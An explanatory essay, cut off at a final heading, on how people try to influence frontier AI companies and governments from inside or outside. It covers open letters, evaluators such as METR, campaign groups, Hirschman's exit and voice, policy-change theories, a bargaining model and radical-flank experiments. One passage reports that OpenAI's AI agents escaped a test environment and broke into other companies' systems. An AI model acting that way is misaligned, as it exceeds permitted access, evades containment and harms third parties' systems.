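# Inside and outside strategies for influencing AI development

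## What inside and outside strategies are

People who want companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) more safely can work inside the companies and governments that shape it, or put pressure on them from outside. For example, a machine-learning researcher might believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as by escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. The researcher could do safety work at a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They could join a government body that tests those models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Or they could campaign against both, because they think the companies are racing and the government is letting them. A company employee sees unreleased models and talks to the people who decide what happens to them, but can be fired.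 A campaigner can speak freely but knows mostly what the companies choose to publish.

An inside strategy is an attempt to change an organization's decisions from a position the organization grants, such as a job, an advisory role or trusted private access. An outside strategy uses protest, lawsuits, elections, public criticism or public opinion to try to change those decisions by making it more damaging for the organization to keep them.

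Both definitions apply to one organization at a time. A civil servant at the AI Security Institute has an inside position in the British government but not at OpenAI, unless OpenAI offers some private access. Because an inside strategy depends on a person's position and an outside strategy on how the person applies pressure, someone can use both at once, as an employee does by criticizing their employer in the press.

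### Where the words come from

The terms "insider" and "outsider" predate the debate about AI. *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*, by Marsh, Toke and colleagues, credits the political scientist Wyn Grant with developing them in 1978 to distinguish, roughly, British interest groups that the government consults from those it does not. *Pressure Politics*, a 2004 review of the distinction, acknowledges that changes in British politics had opened it to new criticisms, but keeps it because inclusion and exclusion still matter in politics.

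It is safer to apply the labels "inside" and "outside" to actions than to whole organizations, because an organization may use both kinds of strategy. *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy* (Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues, 2023) studied climate policymaking in Czechia, Finland, Ireland and Sweden and found that the type of organization did not dictate its strategy. Environmental groups such as Greenpeace lobbied as well as demonstrated, and fossil fuel companies ran media campaigns as well as lobbying. Organizations tended to do what their collaborators and like-minded groups did.

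AI safety picked up the terms by another route, through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and from which many people in AI safety came. Animal advocates in and around that movement had long been split between "welfarists", who wanted better conditions on farms, and "abolitionists", who wanted no animal farming at all. *A new framing to replace welfarism vs abolitionism*, an essay from the animal-advocacy group Pax Fauna, proposed "inside game" and "outside game" instead. Its author had organized for Direct Action Everywhere, which disrupted restaurants to demand total animal liberation, and had looked down on The Humane League, which pressed corporations for cage-free eggs. The essay presents the two groups as partners. Insiders win small reforms and become familiar to decision-makers. Outsiders then create a crisis that makes ignoring the movement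 worse for decision-makers than responding to it, and the insiders negotiate the settlement. The essay acknowledges that real groups don't divide so neatly, since The Humane League has also held protests and Direct Action Everywhere has helped to pass bans on fur. In 2023, advocates of a pause in AI development applied the same terms to AI.

The essay's author learned the phrase "inside-outside strategy" from the movement writers Mark and Paul Engler, but assumed it was older than their work. The Englers had already noticed that people meant different things by it. *Climate of Change* (Engler and Engler, 2013) looked back at the failed attempt to pass a US climate law in 2009 and 2010. Washington environmental groups said they wanted outside pressure, but treated it as backup for a deal they had drafted themselves. Grassroots organizers saw it as the foundation of a campaign, built over years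 and with its own demands. Agreement that a movement needs both strategies can therefore hide a disagreement about who decides what the movement demands.

### Position, visibility, tone and demand

The usual picture of insiders and outsiders combines four separate things: a person's position, whether they work privately or publicly, whether their tone is cooperative or adversarial, and whether they demand incremental or sweeping change. In this picture, an insider works quietly, gets on with the people in charge and asks for small changes, while an outsider is loud, hostile and wants sweeping change. *The invisible side of AI governance*, a 2026 essay by a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, makes a similar point about its own categories, which tend to occur together in practice but don't have to.

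CeSIA is an independent organization, but its co-founder estimates that 70% of its work is invisible, consisting of private memos and letters to a single policymaker. Tone varies even in private. The essay describes a "bazooka" style, in which a visitor delivers prepared talking points regardless of what the official needs, and a "useful assistant" style, in which the visitor helps with whatever the official is working on that month and waits to be asked about the larger risks. The essay argues that a visitor can risk the bazooka style in a legislature with hundreds of members, because there is always another member to try. But in a ministry where only three or four people matter and all know each other, one bad meeting can end the visitor's access.

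Whether a group works inside or outside also doesn't determine what it asks for. Insiders usually ask for things already within the range of respectable opinion, such as the questions on whistleblower protection that CeSIA helped to get into an international reporting framework for AI developers. But a campaigner can ask for a total ban in a private meeting, and street protesters can ask for just a published safety policy. These distinctions matter when interpreting evidence. An experiment that finds insults reduce support for a movement has tested tone, so a polite public campaign may still do well.

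### Hard cases

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement was an outside strategy toward the government, because the signers held no position there and appealed to it publicly. Its influence still came from their jobs inside AI companies. It put little pressure on their employers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

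Another open letter combined inside and outside strategies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their own employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI. The signers used their positions inside the companies and also made their disagreement public.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is another case where people's position shaped what they asked for. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praised its wording because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether the time to act had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects advanced AI to be disastrous by default, objected in the same post that this wording was "softpedaling". A blunter letter would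 probably have had fewer signatures from senior staff.

An independent evaluator is harder to classify as inside or outside. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact their own non-public information, and they could leave the pilot without an announcement until they had approved some of that information for publication. METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its judgment calls, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim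 that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies supply model access and usage credits.

By the definition above, METR was pursuing an inside strategy, since it depended on access that the companies granted and could withdraw. Publication added some outside pressure. The balance between the two has shifted over time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. When METR tests a released model without the developer's involvement, it has no inside position.

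ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), does much of its work in private meetings with legislators. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports 140 introductory briefings with UK parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. The group began with no contacts in Parliament. This is largely elite persuasion, which means winning over the few people who make decisions, such as officials, legislators and executives, without first mobilizing the public. A first meeting is hardly a granted position, but repeated meetings and requests for advice can turn into one. ControlAI also asks each legislator to take a public stance and gives constituents a tool for emailing their representatives, and both make it politically harder for legislators to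 do nothing. Its allies include a sitting legislator, Luciana Berger of the House of Lords, whom Ahmed (2026) names in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* as leading the push through ControlAI.

Some chief executives of AI companies also call for restraint. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed "Pacing the Frontier". Neither needs a strategy for influencing a company that he runs. Like anyone else, an executive can lobby the government in private or appeal to it in public, but with far better access than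 most. His motive is hard to judge. The call may be sincere, or it may be safety-washing, the use of safety work or safety language to look responsible without changing what is risky. Continuing to build at full speed does not prove the call insincere because, as experts told Nolan, a company that slows alone may fall behind less careful rivals. How an executive uses the powers he already has is better evidence, and Altman did say that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

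### Who is trying to change which decisions

Most efforts to influence AI development target the decisions of frontier AI companies and governments. The companies decide what to train, when to release it, how much computing power and staff to give to safety, and what outsiders may see. Governments decide whether companies must disclose risks, submit to testing or stop, and whether to seek agreements with other countries.

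Safety staff are employees of a frontier AI company who work on making its AI safe or who joined mainly for that reason. They try to change company decisions from within. Government institutes and offices, such as the AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office, test models, advise ministers or carry out the law. Evaluators such as METR supply evidence to companies and governments. Think tanks and policy groups such as CeSIA write proposals and brief officials. Campaign groups include ControlAI; PauseAI, which organizes legal protests for a halt to frontier development; and the more confrontational Stop AI. Funders influence all of this by choosing which groups to fund. CeSIA's co-founder suspects that they favor work that is more visible to them.

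Opponents of regulation use the same methods. A network of political committees called Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who share its pro-AI agenda and oppose those who do not. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

### From quiet work to public conflict

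Until 2022, people worried about advanced AI mostly used inside strategies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people who hoped to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit joined organizations such as DeepMind in the early 2010s. Others went into government or think tanks. The public had little interest in the subject, so a public campaign would have had few people to mobilize.

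OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first large public appeals followed within months. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A shorter statement in May called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but asked for no restrictions. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leading researchers signed the pause letter, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the May statement. Inside work was also getting results. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain set up its institute, and in 2024 the EU passed its AI Act, which included testing and transparency rules that safety advocates had championed. But President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken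 and delay parts of its act.

Public campaigning grew in 2025, with hunger strikes aimed at AI companies and, in October, a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI was also expanding its private briefings, and by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office that month, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported. Thousands of people marched in later months, and several safety staff resigned in public. After "Pacing the Frontier", people other than campaigners were also asking about slowing down.

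### Kinds of evidence and what they have in common

Researchers have studied pressure and persuasion in several ways. In experiments, they randomly assign people to read about different kinds of activist groups and then ask whom they support. Many of these studies concern a radical flank, the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of its other groups. Random assignment makes it clear what caused a difference in answers, but a change in questionnaire answers may not lead to a change in law. Statistical studies get closer to real decisions by comparing places or periods with more and less protest, but their results are harder to interpret because people may protest where opinion is already moving their way. Surveys measure what the public or officials say they want, and some measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues.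 Historical comparisons look at whole campaigns, such as those against nuclear weapons, but there are few such campaigns and they differ from AI in many ways. For single events in AI, the main method is process tracing, which tests a claim about what caused the event by checking whether each step the claim implies left the expected evidence.

All of these methods are ways to work around the fact that nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. In ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, for example, García Martínez reports that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, that numbers then rose steadily to 40 or 50, and that growth sped up after that as supporters introduced colleagues. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. But over the same period, sexualized deepfakes became a political issue and AI became far more visible in daily life, and García Martínez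 counts both as causes of the growth. Separating their effects from those of ControlAI's briefings would require observing the same Parliament over the same two years without ControlAI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* instead compares the campaign with three others, Climate Vote, Results UK and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, on recruitment rates, staffing and advantages at launch. This comparison can show whether ControlAI recruited quickly for its size, but not whether the recruits changed anything the government did.

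Claims for inside work have the same weakness and are harder to check. CeSIA's co-founder opened *The invisible side of AI governance* with a list of policy outcomes and attributed them to insiders. A colleague replied that outside pressure may have created the conditions in which insiders could act. The co-founder partly accepts this in the essay, but adds that someone still had to do the work. If an outcome needed both, there is no correct way to divide the credit. Similar disputes surround California's AI laws and the company slowdowns of 2026. Marches and lawsuits leave public records, but a safety researcher who privately tries to talk a manager out of a risky release may leave none, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Published evidence therefore covers outside strategies much better than inside ones, and a thin record of inside successes could mean either that there were few or that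 few people heard about them.

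## Arguments for each strategy and for combining them

Much of the argument about strategy is theoretical because little published evidence covers inside work. The case for working inside starts with knowledge and access. An employee of a frontier AI company knows which safety techniques the company already uses, while an outsider has to guess what is missing. The employee can also try new techniques on unreleased models and can sometimes get a fix adopted by convincing one manager.

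The argument for working outside AI companies is based on incentives. A company racing its rivals may understand a risk and take it anyway, in which case a better explanation from an employee won't change much. Outsiders can give companies stronger reasons to avoid the risk, and can do so for every company at once. Working inside is therefore more useful when managers are mistaken about a risk and need better information, and working outside is more useful when competition leads them to accept it.

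### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of what unhappy members of an organization can do. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organization, makes people slower to leave and so more likely to try voice first.

The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to a researcher who might quit than to one who will stay whatever happens. But the manager has to believe that the researcher would leave, that losing the researcher would do harm, and that a change of policy would prevent it. A researcher who is easy to replace has little leverage, and so does one who has clearly decided to leave anyway.

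Actual exit can weaken voice. In Hirschman's example, when a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality are often the first to move their children to private schools, and they are also the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it. The same could happen to a safety team. If a team has ten researchers and the two who object most strongly to a release resign over it, only the eight who minded it less will be there to object to the next one.

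People who leave an AI company are still affected by what it builds. Hirschman observed that people who will still suffer from an organization's decisions after leaving have a reason to resign in protest and fight it from outside. Several safety staff have moved from inside to outside roles in this way, and people who do so bring knowledge that few campaigners have.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reappraisal written after the book's fiftieth anniversary, argues that leaders respond when members can leave easily and also when they can't leave at all, because people who are stuck have a reason to organize and explain what needs to change. Leaders are least responsive when leaving is possible but difficult, so making exit easier doesn't always make them more responsive. In AI, a researcher with good offers from rival companies can leave fairly easily, while the public can't opt out of the effects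 of advanced AI. A researcher who would have to give up valuable shares to leave may get the least response, because the financial loss makes a threat to leave unconvincing, while the option of leaving makes organizing seem unnecessary.

### Three accounts of how policy changes

Hirschman's theory mainly concerns people who already belong to an organization. Political scientists have asked more broadly why governments ignore an idea for years and then adopt it. In three of their accounts, insiders and outsiders have different roles. All three are about governments, so they apply to a company's decisions only by analogy.

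**Policy windows.** In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that policymaking consists of three mostly separate streams. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes them as the problems competing for policymakers' attention, the solutions that people inside and outside government are developing, and current political conditions. An idea gets onto the agenda when someone joins the three streams during a "policy window", which is often brief. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who put time and money into joining them. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a crisis or accident can open a window, and even a newly appointed judge can shift the political stream.

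Policy solutions often have to be ready before a problem gets attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to shift to another problem before anyone can develop options from scratch, and that most windows for policy change close unused. After a serious AI accident, a minister might have a few weeks to act and would probably turn to whatever proposal already existed. If this is right, insiders' years of quiet drafting can look worthless until such a window opens, while outsiders who win attention without a proposal ready may lose it before they can use it.

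A training resource from Cochrane, a health-research organization, divides the work of policymaking between visible and hidden participants. The visible ones, such as ministers, interest group leaders and journalists, deal with problems and politics, while the hidden ones, such as civil servants, academic specialists and analysts, deal with policies. This is close to the split between outsiders and insiders, although ministers are highly visible insiders.

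Khan, Smith and Meyer object that Kingdon's model underrates the media, public opinion and social movements, and they add a fourth "social stream" to account for them. If they are right, the original model understates outsiders' influence. Researchers also define the theory's terms inconsistently. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, but they cite an earlier review which found that researchers used the same vocabulary without sharing definitions. Such loose terms make it easy to explain almost any success afterwards as good use of a policy window.

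**Long stability and sudden change.** Frank Baumgartner, Bryan Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, use limited attention to explain why most policies barely change from year to year and a few change enormously. A government can deal with thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to a community of specialists. A single interest that dominates such a community has what they call a policy monopoly, which depends on the policy having a simple and favorable public image. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents portrayed nuclear power as dangerous and environmentally damaging. A new image attracts people who had stayed out of the issue, and campaigners who fail in one venue, such as Congress, can try another, such as a state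 legislature.

On this account, insiders can win small adjustments while the specialists are in control, but large changes usually require outsiders to mobilize. Even then, officials often weaken reforms when they settle the details, so insiders still matter. They also matter afterwards, because a burst of change can create institutions that last long after the public loses interest, and someone has to run them.

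US crime policy shows both the pattern and the difficulty of explaining it. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they can't tell which of the three was the main cause, because each reinforced the others. They also looked at yearly changes in 60 categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2003, and found more tiny and huge changes, and fewer moderate ones, than a bell curve would predict. This is good evidence that policy moves in bursts, but it doesn't show that campaigners cause them. The theory's own analogy is a sandpile, where one more grain can start a landslide after many that seemed to do nothing. If policy works like that, people will give too much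 credit to the last protest before a new law and too little to the earlier ones.

Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, starts from what people believe. The textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions* quotes a definition of an advocacy coalition as people in many positions, such as officials, interest group leaders and researchers, who share basic values and a view of the problem and who coordinate over time. Insiders and outsiders can therefore belong to the same coalition. For example, a civil servant who tests AI models might be allied with a campaigner who wants stricter testing, and two employees of the same company might be opponents.

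Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe three levels of belief: deep values, core beliefs about a particular policy area, and narrower secondary beliefs. They expect secondary beliefs to change most easily. An insider might therefore persuade a skeptical executive to change how the company runs a test, but would struggle to persuade them that nobody should build superintelligence. People in opposing coalitions are also prone to the "devil shift", a tendency to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Outsiders and company executives who have little contact with each other may be especially prone to it.

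Sabatier argued in 1988 that a government's policy would not change significantly while the coalition defending the status quo stayed in power. *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change* (Policy & Politics, 2023) makes this more precise by examining which coalition controls the veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a change requires. Persuasion may achieve more than this suggests, since Baumgartner and colleagues cite research in which opposing groups that kept dealing with each other adjusted some beliefs and reached substantial compromises. The International Public Policy Association notes that tests of the hypotheses in Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework have had mixed results, and that it is unclear whether a coalition needs shared core beliefs.

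The three accounts imply different strategies for an AI safety group in a year when policy isn't changing. Kingdon's suggests drafting a proposal and waiting for an opening. Baumgartner and Jones's suggests changing how people see AI, or finding a legislature or court that hasn't yet taken up the issue. Sabatier's suggests working out who can block a policy change and then replacing them or winning them over.

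### A bargaining model

A simple model shows how inside and outside work could each fail alone but succeed together. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let independent experts test each model before release. Agreeing would cost the company *c*. If it refuses, outside pressure has a probability *p* of bringing a harsher outcome, such as a strict law, which would cost the company *L*. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of *pL*, and the company accepts if *c* is less than *pL*. In the table, *L* is 100, and all the numbers are illustrative.

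| Situation | *c* | *p* | *pL* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 0.05 | 5 | Refuses |
| Outsiders alone | 10 | 0.08 | 8 | Refuses |
| Insiders alone | 7 | 0.05 | 5 | Refuses |
| Both | 7 | 0.08 | 8 | Accepts |
| Both, but managers distrust the insiders | 10 | 0.08 | 8 | Refuses |

The outsiders raise *p*, perhaps by getting a bill closer to passing. The insiders lower *c* by designing a cheaper version of the measure, for example by running the tests while the company is already preparing the release. Neither change is enough on its own. In the last row, the pressure that made a deal possible also leads managers to suspect the insiders of helping the campaign and shut them out of planning. Nobody designs the cheaper version, *c* goes back to 10, and the deal fails.

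Either strategy can sometimes work alone. With the original cost of 10, outsiders could win by raising *p* above 0.10, and with the original *p* of 0.05, insiders could win by cutting *c* below 5. When both strategies are needed, each group can truthfully say that the company would have refused without it.

The model can also include the threat of exit. Suppose that insiders have cut *c* to 7 but *p* is still 0.05. If they can credibly threaten resignations that would add 3 to the company's expected cost of refusing, that cost rises to 8 and the company accepts.

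Two of the model's assumptions make outside pressure look more effective than it may be. The first is that accepting the measure ends the threat. If some campaigners would carry on, so that accepting lowers *p* only from 0.08 to 0.04, then accepting saves the company an expected 4 but costs it 7. The second is that the company cannot fight back. If it could cut *p* from 0.08 to 0.02 by spending 3 on lobbying, refusing would cost a total of 5, still less than the 7 for the measure. The AI industry's election spending makes that a realistic option.

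The model also treats managers as caring only about cost. A manager who wants the tests for safety's sake will in effect see a lower *c*, so the model can account for sincere persuasion. Managers act on their own estimate of *p*, and they may dismiss a bill as hopeless until a colleague they trust tells them it could pass.

### When the strategies help or hinder each other

The simplest reason for insiders and campaigners to coordinate is timing. If a campaign peaks in March and the insiders finish a cheaper version of its proposal in September, the company may refuse both. But coordination puts the insiders' position at risk, because managers will probably stop confiding in an employee they learn is planning with campaigners. Insiders protect their access if they can truthfully say they don't direct the campaign.

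One drawback of deniability is that insiders who don't control the campaigners can't promise that the pressure will stop if the company agrees, and that promise is much of what makes agreeing worthwhile. Campaigners can get around this by saying publicly what they want and sticking to it. Managers can then see what would end the pressure, and the insiders don't have to speak for anyone. Secret coordination is riskier, since both groups would look dishonest if it came out. Deniability is also hard to keep in AI safety, a small field where many people in companies, evaluators and campaign groups came from the same movement, so managers may assume the groups are coordinating even when they aren't.

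The two groups' demands don't have to be identical. A campaign that asks for more can make the insiders' request look moderate, although a radical flank can also discredit the moderates. But the measure insiders offer has to satisfy enough of the campaigners to lower *p*. If the campaigners want a ban on superintelligence and the insiders offer tests before release, the tests may barely lower it. Insiders can also settle for less than the pressure could have won, especially when they treat outsiders as mere backup, as in the Englers' account of the US climate bill.

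Losing access matters most where only a few people can make the decision, as in the ministries that CeSIA's co-founder described and in frontier AI companies, where a handful of executives make the largest decisions. The main practical argument for dividing roles between organizations is that a group will find it hard to keep an executive's trust while organizing marches outside the executive's office, whereas a group that never had access has less to lose by protesting.

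### The case against dividing roles

The best argument against dividing roles is that insiders may lower *p* as well as *c*. Respected safety researchers make a company look responsible, and a legislator who might have voted for a strict law may decide that the experts are managing the risks. Suppose that outsiders alone could raise *p* to 0.11, which is enough for the company to accept the measure at its full cost of 10. Insiders then cut the cost to 7, but their presence reassures legislators and *p* falls to 0.06. The company now refuses a measure that it would have accepted without the insiders. Insiders may also help the company build better products and attract more talent, and the model includes neither effect.

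Hirschman described something similar in the US government during the Vietnam War, drawing on an account by the former official James Thomson. President Johnson's administration tolerated a few doubters and treated them as its official devil's advocates. This let their colleagues feel that they had heard both sides, and made the doubters' objections predictable and therefore easy to discount. The doubters stayed partly because they hoped to have influence later. Hirschman still thought that if a government can do enormous harm, it may be valuable to have some reluctant people inside when the crisis comes.

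But that reasoning gets stronger as the organization gets worse, so it can justify staying indefinitely. Dividing roles makes staying easier to excuse, because an insider who achieves nothing can always say that pressure is someone else's job. Insiders can partly guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them resign and telling someone outside the company, which would also make their threat to leave more credible.

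The argument doesn't show that every insider should leave, because without insiders the cost of safety measures may stay high, and outsiders may be unable to tell real measures from safety-washing. The argument applies most strongly to well-known insiders, since a famous researcher who appears in the company's publicity may reassure many more legislators than an engineer who quietly improves a monitoring system.

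## Experiments on radical groups and support for moderate ones

A movement's radical groups could make its moderate ones look reasonable by comparison or discredit them along with the rest of the movement. Researchers call the resulting change in a moderate group's support or success the radical flank effect, which is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose. A disruptive protest outside an AI company, for example, could help or hurt the work of a policy group that briefs officials about AI.

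The best-known early evidence comes from the US civil rights movement. In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate Black organizations had received more funding as radical ones emerged. But this doesn't show that the radicals caused the increase, since donors may have been reacting to the same events that produced the radicals. The causation could also be reversed. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that a group may turn to radical tactics as a last resort because moderates are already winning the public's attention. Moderates may also gain support because they adopt more popular positions to set themselves apart from the radicals.

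### Two experiments with fictional groups

Simpson and colleagues avoided these problems by inventing the groups and randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of them. They recruited 2,772 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and ran one experiment on animal rights and another on climate change. Each participant read about a group whose tactics and demands varied between participants, answered questions about it, and then read about a moderate group that was described the same way to everyone.

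In the animal rights experiment, the group that varied wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals. It either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, doused streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Tactics and demands varied separately, so the researchers could tell which mattered.

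The table gives average answers about the moderate group, on a 7-point scale for animal rights and a 100-point scale for climate.

| Answers about the moderate group | Animal rights: other group peaceful | Animal rights: other group radical | Climate: other group peaceful | Climate: other group radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seem | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.14 | 14.94 |
| Identification with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.78 | 59.02 |
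| Support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.31 | 73.15 |
| Willingness to act for it | – | – | 48.88 | 53.13 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both experiments, but only by about 0.14 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, there would be about a 54% chance that a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics supported the moderate group more than a randomly chosen person who had read about peaceful ones. The radicals lost far more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for the group that used radical tactics was 2.99, compared with 3.94 when the same group was peaceful.

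The researchers explain the moderates' gain as a contrast effect. A group that lobbies and holds peaceful demonstrations seems less radical next to one that throws stones, so people identify with it more and then support it more. The averages fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Simpson and colleagues measured how radical the moderates seemed and how much people identified with them without manipulating either. Some participants may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them. The researchers also acknowledge that describing the groups in quick succession probably favored contrast. If weeks had passed between the descriptions, dislike of the radicals might have spread to the moderates instead.

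Radical demands did much less than radical tactics. They increased identification with the moderate animal rights group, but had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. This weakens the argument that a campaign can make insiders' requests look moderate just by asking for more. The largest gains for moderates came when the other group combined radical tactics with moderate demands. In the climate experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about 5 points when the demands were moderate and by less than 3 when they were radical. The animal rights results had the same pattern, but in both experiments the difference could be due to chance.

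### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

*Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) tested the effect with real groups in Britain. Just Stop Oil, which demanded an end to new oil and gas licenses, blocked the M25 motorway around London from November 7 to 11, 2022. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the blockade and reached 1,415 of them again between November 14 and 21. The researchers expected support to rise for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group.

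Support for the moderate group rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for disruptive climate groups and so has an interest in the result, but the study behind the figures appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. James Ozden, who co-wrote it, described the strategy to Grist as "a good-cop, bad-cop approach".

Questioning the same people twice rules out the possibility that the second survey happened to reach more environmentalists. But the blockade was national news, so there was no comparison group that had missed it. The UN's annual climate summit also opened the day before the blockade began, and coverage of it could have increased support for Friends of the Earth. The research team wrote in Big Issue that awareness of the protest made people more likely to support the moderate group. But people who notice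 climate protests may also pay more attention to other climate news, so the link between awareness and support doesn't show what caused the increase. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) says that surveys around real events give very little support to the radical flank effect.

### When moderates don't gain

Other experiments have found no benefit for moderates. The largest, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transportation or damage to infrastructure, while a control group read about none of them. The study found no evidence that the extreme tactics increased support for a more moderate climate group.

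In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) describe a German experiment that used a group people already knew. They showed 1,698 people one of three versions of a news report about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters either demonstrated in a park, blocked the street next to it, or blocked the street and were attacked by drivers. None of the versions changed how people felt about Fridays for Future, the moderate group known for school strikes, or about Last Generation, the group known for gluing its members to roads. One explanation is that a single article can't do much to change opinions formed over years of news coverage. Of those who read about the park protest, 23% later said that the protesters had blocked the street, perhaps because they had come to expect that of climate activists.

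What moderates say about radicals may also matter. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, found that a radical flank increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions rather than endorsing them. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the moderates said nothing about the radicals and still gained a little support, so criticism may not always be necessary. But the researchers warn that opponents could erase or even reverse the gain by persuading the public that the two groups are really one. In Britain, the Conservative minister Grant Shapps tried this by calling the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", as Berglund and colleagues recount, although Labour's leader had called the group "pathetic".

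The effect may also depend on people's politics. Simpson and colleagues found much the same effect among Republicans, Democrats and independents in their experiments, but a study of German news found different effects on left-leaning and right-leaning sites. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify attitudes to Fridays for Future in 225,121 reader comments. They measured how those attitudes changed after a month with more articles about Last Generation, using articles about Fridays for Future as the baseline. On left-leaning sites, every ten extra articles about Last Generation raised the odds of a more favorable comment about the moderates by 7%, while ten about Fridays for Future lowered them by 10%. On right-leaning sites, ten extra articles about Last Generation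 lowered the odds by 5%, while ten about Fridays for Future raised them by 4%.

This pattern didn't last. As coverage accumulated over longer periods, comments on right-leaning sites became less favorable to the moderates, by about the same amount whichever group the articles covered. Comments on left-leaning sites became more favorable, but the increase was smaller after articles about Last Generation than after articles about Fridays for Future. The study wasn't an experiment, and people who comment on news articles are unusually engaged, so it is better evidence about how protest affects partisans than about how it affects the general public. But it suggests that a small average gain could hide a loss among people who were already hostile.

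### Support for the radicals, the cause and the policy

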